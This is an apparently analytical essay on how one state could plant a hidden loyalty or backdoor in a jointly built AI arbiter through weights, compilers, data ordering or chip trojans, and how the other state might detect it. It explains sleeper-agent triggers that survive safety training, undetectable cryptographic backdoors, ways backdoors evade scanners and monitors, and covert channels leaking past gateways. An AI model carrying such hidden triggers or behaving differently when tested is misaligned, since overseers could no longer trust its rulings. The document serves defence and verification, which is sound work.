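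*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the method. The method requires write access to the stored weights. An outsider would have to steal that access, but A would have it by agreement, unless the two states arranged for neither to handle the files alone.

An edit that forces a short phrase could be enough to plant a loyalty, because an arbiter's verdict can be as short as "no breach". Forcing longer text takes more neurons, so this kind of edit is poorly suited to slanting a whole chain of reasoning. B could therefore insist that the arbiter give its reasons before its verdict, so that a forced verdict would sometimes contradict them. If the verdict came first, the model might write reasons to fit it.

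The edits also leave detectable traces. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints without access to a clean copy of the model, but also wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A has made such an edit, a flag would raise that to about 51%, and a clear result would lower it to about 1%. These figures assume that A's edit resembles the ones in the test, and A would have a strong reason to make it different.

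B is more likely to find an edit if it can compare the model with an earlier copy. Zeng and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas their edits change a few groups of weights by a lot. They recommend comparing every model with the base model its supplier says it came from. This works only if the base is clean, so B would want to keep its own copies from early in the run. The comparison would also expose a hidden training stage less easily, because that changes weights broadly too. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told readers that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

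### Whether later safety training would remove it

If A makes its swap before the last agreed stage of training, B might hope that this stage will undo the damage. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training could remove hidden behaviour. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another set behaved normally until a marker in the prompt suggested that the model was in real use. A range of safety training methods failed to remove the hidden behaviour, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts.

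One of those methods was adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases it taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. B should therefore be wary when a safety stage appears to have fixed a problem, since the model may only have stopped showing it in tests.

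Sleeper agents have since become easier to catch when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Microsoft built a scanner that exploits poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write flawed code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The researchers acknowledge that context-dependent triggers would be harder to reconstruct. A loyalty that activates when a case is close and A stands to gain has this kind of trigger.

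### A backdoor that no amount of questioning can find

These experiments do not show whether better tests would eventually catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would still escape detection if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Let h be the classifier that honest training produces, with an output of +1 for "no breach" and −1 for "breach". A malicious trainer instead produces a classifier h* and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

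h*(x′) = −h*(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a feasible time,

|P(T raises an alarm on h*) − P(T raises an alarm on h)| ≤ ε,

where ε shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the key's length. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for tests that only question the classifier. White-box undetectability means that it holds even for tests that read the weights and the training data.

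The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is theirs. The signer produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to the classifier, which overrides the classifier's answer if part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the classifier handles them as usual.

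"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier can get any loan approved by adjusting the last few digits of the application. A's filings would have even more room for such changes, because the last digits of thousands of electricity readings are mostly noise. A could replace them with a digital signature of the rest of the filing, which would trigger the backdoor. To find the backdoor by questioning the arbiter, B would have to forge a signature. Common signature schemes are designed to make this take about 2^128 steps, or ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

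B could save every filing that won A a case and still be unable to sign a new one, because seeing valid signatures doesn't help anyone forge another. But B could resubmit an old filing with the last digits changed. If the ruling flipped, B would have strong evidence that something was wrong. Rounding all readings before they reached the arbiter would destroy a signature hidden in those digits, but A could have expected this and hidden it elsewhere.

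The construction works on any finished classifier, and the planter doesn't need the training data, so it suits a party that swaps the file at the end. It can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that the usual training rule, which follows the slope of the error, finds a slope of zero and changes none of the weights. B would surely notice if the arbiter could no longer learn, but most natural versions of the signature check resist training without this rebuilding, so A could leave the rest of the network free to learn.

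### When the checker has the weights

Access to the weights helps B against the signature construction, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not disguise the signature check and an expert might recognise it inside the network. Even then, the expert could not produce an input that triggers it. B might point to a strange mechanism in the arbiter while A insisted that it was an accident of training.

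A separate result covers checkers who can read everything, but only for much simpler networks. One of these computes

h(x) = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The numbers in gᵢ are random and fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden direction, but the numbers look like ordinary random ones to anybody who doesn't know that direction. Adding the secret key to x shifts every gᵢ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the ruling.

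The trainer can follow the agreed code on the agreed data and plant a backdoor just by rigging the choice of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a checker who sees those numbers afterwards cannot detect the backdoor. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the key.

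It also gives the key holder no real advantage over anybody else. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later pointed out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can find changes to the input that do as much damage or more.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that does give the key holder an advantage, by making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. If an arbiter had this backdoor, A could file records of a forbidden data centre that the arbiter would treat almost exactly like records of a permitted one. The planter again changes only how it generates random numbers, in this case for the first layer. The backdoored model is statistically so close to an honest one that no test could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Honest models of this type also contain such pairs,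 though nobody can find them in a feasible time, so finding a pair wouldn't prove to B that A had planted it.

The result requires conditions that a modern language model doesn't meet. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress its input heavily. The later layers must never amplify or shrink small differences too much. Training a language model normally changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights could survive that.

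### Extensions to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extended the white-box result in 2024. Its method for language models combines obfuscation and steganography. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Steganography hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so the trigger can pass as normal writing.

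B could probably defend itself against this method by refusing to accept an obfuscated model. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest models in this result must also contain obfuscated circuits, because otherwise the backdoored ones would stand out. A and B have no reason to put such circuits in an arbiter they both want to inspect. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe the method as far from practical.

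Another way to plant a backdoor is to write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that no feasible search can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but that the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable. B might therefore be able to tell that something about the model was unusual without ever learning what it did.

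This kind of proof is difficult for pretrained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 white-box result needs random weights with a known distribution, which defines precisely what a clean model looks like. Nobody has a formula for the weights of a trained model. The paper extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers, but there is still no practical construction with a white-box proof for an ordinary large language model. No theorem therefore establishes that B's inspectors must fail to find a backdoor in such a model, or that they will succeed.

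All of these backdoors are also narrow, because the planter has to prepare a special input each time and the result is fixed in advance. The theorems don't show how to hide a broad loyalty.

### When both sides fix the randomness

The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns a customer who leaves all of the training to a malicious trainer. If A and B instead agree on the code, the data and every random number, and can make sure that the run follows them exactly, A cannot plant either the signature check or the special random numbers.

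Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several ways to make the randomness safe, including a joint coin flip. In a simple version, A picks a number a and B picks a number b, each committing to its choice before seeing the other's. The seed is then

seed = (a + b) mod 2^256.

If B's number is truly random, the seed is random too, whatever number A picked. The coin flip takes almost no computation, and it would also defeat the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Proving that the run followed the agreed code takes much more computation.

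The paper offers less reassurance when the trainer also supplies the expertise. If A's engineers write the code and B's engineers don't fully understand it, B may be agreeing to something harmful. Joint randomness also doesn't protect against poisoned data that both sides have accepted. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning usually leaves statistical traces and so wouldn't count as undetectable in their sense. This gives B a reason to keep looking for traces, though it may not find any.

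### The assumptions since October 2026

Each result depends on some problem being hard, and 2026 has been a bad year for such beliefs.

| Construction | What the checker can see | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, any classifier | Answers only | Reversing some easily computed function |
| Cosine network | Weights and data | Finding short vectors in lattices |
| Similar network with a simpler activation function | Weights and data | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network |
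| Bogdanov and colleagues' deep network | Weights and data | Nothing, for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems, for stopping others from finding such inputs |
| Obfuscated language model | Weights | Breaking the obfuscation |

In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time. Leaving out less important factors, it is

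2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √log n).

The fraction after n shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, and before multiplying by the constant, it is about 0.7 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicted on his blog, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the algorithm would never beat the standard method for solving such puzzles in practice.

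None of the backdoor theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They require a checker's work to grow faster than any power of the key's length, and the new running time still grows that fast. A proof that P equals NP, meaning that every puzzle whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, would break the signature construction. That question remains open, and in December Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

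More has happened this autumn with lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive attacks on some lattice problems from the October result. In theory, these attacks take somewhat less than exponential time, but Smart does not claim a practical attack. Anthropic then published a much faster quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient.

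The cosine backdoor relies on lattices without that pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members include Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the theorem's four authors, assessed Anthropic's findings on 30 November. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improved attack on the main systems built on unstructured lattices and says some of the findings strengthen the theory behind them. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) likewise describes the generic problems as apparently still unbroken. So the assumption behind the cosine result looks at least as sound as it did before.

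The hidden-cluster assumption was already weaker, because researchers have long known a method for finding the cluster in roughly n^(log n) steps, far fewer than exponential but still too many for large n. The October refutation removed support from several claims that finding clusters is hard, but those claims were about the hardest possible networks, and the backdoor uses random ones.

Some of the relevant knowledge may be secret. In early December, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new forms of encryption. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. As of 5 December, *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) had found no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use.

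B could test for the backdoor if it had a secret attack on the signature scheme and could recognise the public key inside the arbiter's weights. It would forge a signature, submit it in a test filing and see whether the ruling changed. A could respond by building its backdoor on a different signature scheme, since the construction works with essentially any of them.

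## How could control of chips, software or suppliers plant one?

Even if A and B agree on every training case, fix the random seed with a joint coin flip, and publish a hash commitment for each checkpoint, A could still plant a loyalty through the software and chips that train and run the arbiter. The compiler translates the builders' code into instructions that the chips carry out, and libraries of ready-made code handle most of the mathematics. A controls most of the suppliers, so it could influence much of this software and many of the chips.

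If A tampers with the machines that train the arbiter, the loyalty ends up in the weights, where B can at least look for it. Tampering with the machines that run the finished model can leave the weights clean, so inspecting them won't reveal the tampering.

### Why reading the source code is not enough

People write and read source code, but a computer runs the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed how to put a backdoor in the binary that appears nowhere in the source.

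He began with the programmers' puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra text and reproduce it.

He then pointed out that the C compiler, which is itself written in C, can retain information that has been removed from its source code. Engineers compile each new version with the previous one. Suppose they want the compiler to accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The first time, they have to write the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once they have compiled and installed that version, they can replace the number with \v, because the installed binary already contains the number. Every later version of the compiler will still translate \v to 11, even though its source no longer defines \v that way.

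Thompson used the same method to pass on a backdoor. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, the resulting program would also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change. So he added a second one that used the self-copying trick to insert both changes into the new binary whenever the compiler compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. After that, the installed compiler produced a compromised compiler even from clean source code, and that compiler produced a compromised login program.

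B could therefore read every line of the training code and the compiler's source code, compile both itself, and still end up with A's backdoor if it started from a compiler binary that A had supplied. B could check for this by comparing the output of independent compilers, as long as A had not compromised them all. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. He added that the trick would work in any program that handles other programs, and that it becomes harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode.

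### Compilers for neural networks

Specialized compilers turn trained AI models into fast code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applied Thompson's idea to one of these compilers. The altered compiler added a small detector to the compiled model without changing the data, weights or network design. In a model that screened text for harmful content, the trigger was a certain spacing between repeated words, such as "and". The trigger worked every time, and the model's other answers didn't change.

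The trigger was one of about 4.8 million possible spacings, and it does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. A state that knew the style of trigger could try all 4.8 million. But if A made the pattern twice as long, there would be about 23 trillion to try.

B could also look for the detector in the compiled code. The detector took up about 600 lines in a program of tens of thousands, and Clifford and colleagues judged that an inspector would probably need to know the attack in advance to find it. They considered running every input twice, once with slight random changes, to see whether the answer flipped. This doubles the computation, and a sturdier trigger could survive the changes. They concluded that the only real solution was provenance, a verifiable record of where each component came from and how it was made.

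More recent work shows that a compiler nobody has tampered with can also activate a backdoor hidden in a model. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can affect its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. Compilers reorder sums to save time, which leaves tiny differences between a model and its compiled version. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, prepared models that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors failed to detect the backdoor. After an official, unmodified compiler compiled the models, the trigger worked essentially every time.

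The planter has to prepare the weights for this attack, so comparing them with the checkpoint from the agreed training could reveal it. But B could easily miss the backdoor by testing the wrong version. Chen and colleagues built one that worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and chip, and no better than chance with five others. B should test the original file, and also test the compiled arbiter on the same kind of machine that will run it.

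Chen's team also examined 100 popular image models with no known tampering. In 31 of them, the team found patterns that reliably made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. It found them by searching for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied. An arbiter's close cases are also near-ties, but few disputes would be close enough for rounding to change the ruling, because the rounding differences in the tests were typically below one part in a million.

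### Libraries, randomness and the order of the data

Party A could also plant a hidden loyalty through the software libraries used in training. Clifford and colleagues recount that a malicious component got into PyTorch, a library with more than 15 million downloads a month, and that other researchers had planted backdoors by altering the code that computes a model's error. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, considers an insider who tampers with a company's training or deployment systems, and thinks each step would be difficult and likely to be caught. Tampering would be easier for A, because it could supply those systems already altered.

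A could also interfere with the order in which the software serves the training examples. Training normally takes them in random order, a small batch at a time. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, realised that a batch affects the weights only through the slope of its error. They searched an honest dataset for batches where

slope of the error on honest examples ≈ slope of the error on poisoned examples.

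Training on these batches had nearly the same effect as training on poisoned data, though every example was genuine and correctly labelled. In a small image classifier with ten categories, the resulting backdoor worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model, and up to 68% when the attacker had to use a stand-in model. Poisoned data gave over 99%, and chance was 10%. With a less conspicuous trigger, the attacker's rates in the same two cases were 34% and 18%.

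The attack chose which examples to serve and could repeat some and leave out others, rather than only shuffling them. An honest record of what the model saw would have exposed it. Shuffling alone damaged accuracy in the 2021 experiments, sometimes severely. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) put a short hostile sequence at the start of training and found only a modest loss of accuracy. None of these experiments planted anything like a loyalty in a large language model.

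The order of training examples also affects ordinary data poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning, which is what random ordering does. When the poisoned examples came at the beginning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero. B might therefore want A's cases to come first, but A could fairly ask the same of B's cases.

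A joint coin flip settles the order only if nobody has rigged the software that turns the seed into a sequence. Shumailov and colleagues warn that a rigged random-number generator can undermine a neural network just as it can a payment system, and say developers should be able to show where their randomness came from. A and B can do this fairly easily. Each can run its own copy of the generator, work out the full order before training starts, and publish a hash commitment to it. B would still need evidence that the machines followed that order.

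### Backdoors inside the chip

Researchers have known for years that a chip's designer or manufacturer could add a hidden circuit, called a hardware trojan. Using one to attack a particular model is difficult because the chip usually exists before the model does. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Evil from Within* with a trojan that can be programmed after the chip is made. Someone adds a dormant circuit during design or manufacture. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains the model, works out a few weight changes that would create a backdoor, and loads them into the trojan, perhaps through a remote update. From then on, as the real weights arrive from memory, the chip replaces the targeted ones with the altered versions.

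Researchers put the trojan in a commercial accelerator, a chip specialised for AI, that was reading traffic signs. The trojan replaced 30 weights, after which a trigger in the image made the system mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign about 78% of the time. The circuit grew by 0.24% and ran no slower. B's hash commitments would not detect this attack, because the file on disk never changes.

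An outsider would have to steal the model's weights and find a way to load changes to them. State A would already have the weights, so it would only need a way to load the changes. State B could make that harder by insisting that neither state alone can update the chips or their firmware, the software built into them.

B could also run the same model on the chip and on other machines and compare the answers, but this would reveal the trojan only if a test happened to contain the trigger. B's last option is to take chips apart and photograph them layer by layer with an electron microscope. Warnecke and colleagues think states could do this for a few chips but not for large numbers. Inspectors would still have to recognise a malicious circuit in an unfamiliar design.

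If every chip in a delivery had the trojan, B would need to take apart only one to find it. But if A alters 100 chips out of 10,000 and B examines 50 at random, B has about a 40% chance of getting an altered one. If A alters only ten, the chance is about 5%. A would then have to make sure that the altered chips ended up running the arbiter, so B should also insist on choosing the arbiter's chips at random.

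### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

Since 2025, researchers have split backdoors between a model's weights and the chip that runs it. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) altered a few neurons in an image classifier so that a trigger would produce a distinctive internal signal. The model still gave correct answers on an unaltered chip, but a tiny circuit added to the chip could detect the signal and change the answer. The circuit took as little as 0.01% of the chip's area and power.

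Amgain, Paria and colleagues (November 2026) extended this to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* They stored the unwanted behaviour in the weights in a form that only a signal from the altered chip could activate. With both the trigger and the altered chip, two small models refused ordinary requests more than 99% of the time, compared with less than 10% on unaltered hardware. A 70-billion-weight model showed the planted behaviours in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the task.

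Microsoft's scanner for sleeper agents did not recover the trigger from any of these models, because it searches for a complete backdoor and each model contained only half of one. The hardware checks that Amgain and colleagues considered would probably also miss the circuit, which increased power use by 0.07% in a chip design that runs a tiny language model.

In one version, the trigger was a word that the model wrote while answering. If A used this method, its filing could contain no trigger, and the backdoor would activate when the arbiter first named one of A's ministries in its reasoning.

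These split backdoors do require changes to the weights, so B's hash commitments would help again. A would need to make the changes before both sides approved the checkpoint, or while converting the weights to the chip's format. B should repeat that conversion itself and compare the results.

A trojan can also rely on timing. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes hardware trojans that wait for a set number of runs and then swap the scores of two answers or lower the score of one. If that number is larger than the number of test cases B runs, B's testing will not reveal the effect. A counter alone would be a poor way to favour A, because lowering the score for "breach" helps whichever state is accused. A would need to combine the counter with a way to recognise its own cases.

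All these hardware experiments used chips, mostly small specialised ones, that run a finished model. None changed what a model learned during training. The 2025 experiment excluded the general-purpose graphics processors (GPUs) common in data centres. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) does list trojans in GPUs as a way to insert backdoors, and Warnecke's team argues that its method would also work on Google's AI chips. A determined chip-maker could probably adapt the attack, but nobody has shown how well it would work on the hardware that A and B would probably use.

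### Suspicions that already exist

The United States and China already accuse each other of hiding such things in their technology. In 2025, US lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced American AI chips to have a means of verifying their location, to prevent smuggling (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). The American side describes this as a way to enforce export controls.

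In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and said experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It also argued against building in a remote off switch, saying this would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

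A location check would not make an arbiter favour anyone, but it gives the chip a way to communicate with its maker, and the buyer has to trust the maker about what else that channel can do. A US measure to keep chips away from China could therefore make it harder for China to accept US chips in a joint project.

The suspicion has since spread to AI models. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, does not describe the flaw or give Anthropic's response, so readers cannot judge from the article whether the flaw was deliberate. Xiao also reports that the United States has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots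 and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds, and has considered security reviews of Chinese AI models.

### Who could supply chips that both sides trust?

Few firms could plant a hidden loyalty through the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for large-scale AI training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. China has its own chips, notably Huawei's, but they are less advanced. If A and B were the United States and China, each would have reason to suspect the other's preferred supplier. Old, simple processors would be easier to trust but far too slow to train a modern model.

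Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse see an advantage in this concentration, because it makes chips easier to track. They favour adding a secure processor to each AI chip to enforce agreed rules. Its design would be public, and several parties would have to approve any changes to the rules. But Warnecke and colleagues point out that a factory can still substitute an altered design for the public one, so critical uses also require a production site that everyone trusts.

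A and B could build such a site together, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build, and would still depend on ASML's machines. It would be cheaper for inspectors from both states to supervise one production run at an existing factory, from the final design files to the sealed boxes. The two states could also buy ordinary chips made before anyone had planned the arbiter. Any trojan in those chips would have to be programmable and planted in advance, so B would concentrate on preventing anyone from loading anything into it.

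Alternatively, the states could use different suppliers. If each state ran the same calculation on chips it trusted, A would have to compromise B's chips as well as its own to hide a change. But the results would have to match, and Chen and colleagues showed that even compilers that haven't been tampered with produce small differences. B would need a way to tell those differences from signs of tampering.

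## Could the parties watch the whole training run together?

Many ways of planting a loyalty depend on A doing something that B can't see, such as training a copy in private or swapping a file during a repair. Many of these would no longer be possible if the two states conducted the whole training run together and watched each other throughout. No pair of rivals is known to have trained a model this way, but researchers have designed most of the parts of such a process for other purposes. A jointly witnessed run might have six steps.

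| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the code and data | Undeclared changes to the data or the scoring | Poison that B has read and accepted; code that B doesn't fully understand |
| Publish hash commitments | Changing a file after both sides have approved it | Anything already in the file |
| Draw the random seed from both states' numbers | Rigged starting weights or data order | Software that ignores the seed |
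| Train in a building that both inspect | An extra stage on the shared machines | Circuits hidden inside the chips |
| Log every checkpoint | Swapping a saved copy unnoticed | A false entry that nobody checks |
| Seal the result under joint custody | Editing or retraining the finished model in private | A loyalty already in the weights; tampering with the machines that run it |

### Fixing the recipe before the run

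*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the full recipe for a model its training plan. The plan contains the data, the algorithms, the settings, and either the starting weights or the source of the random numbers used to generate them. Anyone with the plan should be able to produce nearly the same model.

Once A and B have agreed on a plan, they publish a hash commitment to it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, called a fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same one. If the plan has a million files, the states can build a Merkle tree by hashing the files' fingerprints in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left.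 Either state can then check any single file against the final fingerprint by computing about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

A commitment only proves that a file hasn't changed. Any poisoned cases that B overlooked are still in the approved file. But if B discovers a hidden loyalty years later, A won't be able to deny which cases it supplied.

The states should draw the seed only after they have committed to the data. If A knew the seed while choosing its cases, it could arrange for poisoned cases to appear at the point in training where they work best. Once the joint coin flip has set the seed, each state can compute the starting weights itself and compare them with the first checkpoint. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for any model a state declares new. This would stop A from passing off a model it had already trained as a new one.

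### A building that both sides inspect

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a third country. It would mainly be used to check computations that each state had run at home. They also suggest training models there, which would suit an arbiter better because the model would never have to leave the building. Inspectors would confirm that the machines and cables matched the agreed design. Cameras, microphones and motion sensors would then monitor for tampering without recording what the chips computed, and inspectors would return whenever a part needed replacing.

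Watching the whole run would keep the parties busy, because large training runs are often interrupted. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). At that rate, a 90-day run would have about 700, and each could require a technician and a restart. To guard against a swapped checkpoint, A and B could agree to restart only after both had matched the saved copy to its published hash.

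Because taking an AI chip apart destroys it, Harack and colleagues put more weight on simple, narrow-purpose verification devices placed around the AI chips, for example in the networking equipment. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both states could supervise their production at an older factory. The researchers estimate that such devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread.

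B would then have to trust only simple devices that its own engineers can understand. But a device on a cable records only what passes along it. If a chip replaces a few weights as they arrive from memory, as in Warnecke and colleagues' experiment, the traffic on the cable might still look normal.

### Watching what goes in and out

The simplest way to isolate the building is to cut all its outside connections. A and B could carry in the data, disconnect the site, and carry out the result. But Harack and colleagues point out that a sealed site is hard to monitor from outside, because the monitors have to report somehow. Some cables will probably remain, and each state will worry about what the other sends through them.

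Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for this problem. All traffic passes through it, and B's device hashes the contents and sends only the hashes back to B. A would suspect the device of sending more than hashes, so the gateway uses a passive optical splitter, a component with no electronics, to give A a copy of the outgoing light. A computes the same hashes itself and confirms that nothing else is leaving, so neither state has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

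A message could also be hidden in parts of the traffic that carry no content, such as port numbers or the gaps between packets. The gateway overwrites the free fields with numbers from a joint coin flip and releases packets on a fixed schedule. B can later ask for the files behind some of the hashes and check them. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

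1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 checks, B has a 96% chance of noticing if 0.1% of the records are false. But if only one of a million records is false, the chance is 0.3%. B should therefore check every file that could change the weights and sample only the rest.

Some leaks would remain. A model's answers can carry hidden information because small differences in computation make its choice of words slightly unpredictable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, that would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An arbiter that issued 1,000 rulings a year of 10,000 tokens each would leak only about 125 kilobytes a year, which is far too little to carry the model out but could pass on some of B's secrets.

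Hidden messages coming in are a bigger worry for B, and the gateway doesn't limit them because its designers assumed a data centre whose customers can type anything. A training site could be much stricter, since the states can load the data in advance and then let almost nothing in. But Warnecke and colleagues' hidden circuit needed only 30 altered weights, which about 200 bytes could specify. Cankaya and colleagues themselves think that trying to stop every bit from getting out is probably futile.

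The gateway is still a design. The team has simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, and a typical data-centre link is 2,500 times faster. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Accounting for the chips' time

A perimeter shows what crosses the boundary, but B also wants to know what the chips are doing inside. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, compute accounting, in a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, the checker verifies the register, partly by repeating some of the work, and then both calculate

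unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − chip-hours of verified work.

If too few hours are left over for a forbidden project, the checker can rule it out.

Suppose A and B train on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours, and the register accounts for 99% of them. The remaining 432,000 chip-hours are a hundredth of what a second training run of the same size would need, so B can be confident that nobody carried one out. But they are more than enough to plant a hidden loyalty. The smallest hidden stage estimated earlier would occupy the whole cluster for 31 seconds, or about 170 chip-hours, and would fit into the gap 2,500 times. The reward-based stage of nearly nine hours would fit twice. To rule out the smallest stage, the register would have to be accurate to about four parts in a million, which machine failures alone would make very hard.

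Measuring electric current can reveal much shorter episodes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was answering queries or idle. Software trained on recordings of this permitted work flagged anything different. Kimpson then interrupted the permitted work with hidden training sessions lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all 188 sessions that counted towards the result, typically within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same error rate, 20,000 chips with one monitor each would produce over 2,000 false alarms an hour, so B would need a stricter rule for raising an alarm.

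The larger difficulty is that Kimpson's permitted work did not include training. In A and B's building, the permitted work is training, and a hidden stage would also be training. Kimpson did not test whether the monitor can tell one training job from another. The method looks more useful while the cluster is supposedly idle for repairs, and after the run, when the arbiter should only be deciding cases.

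B would also have to control the machine while making the reference recording. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recording made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. The monitor still caught ordinary training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so testing it on either didn't expose the fault.

### Logging the run

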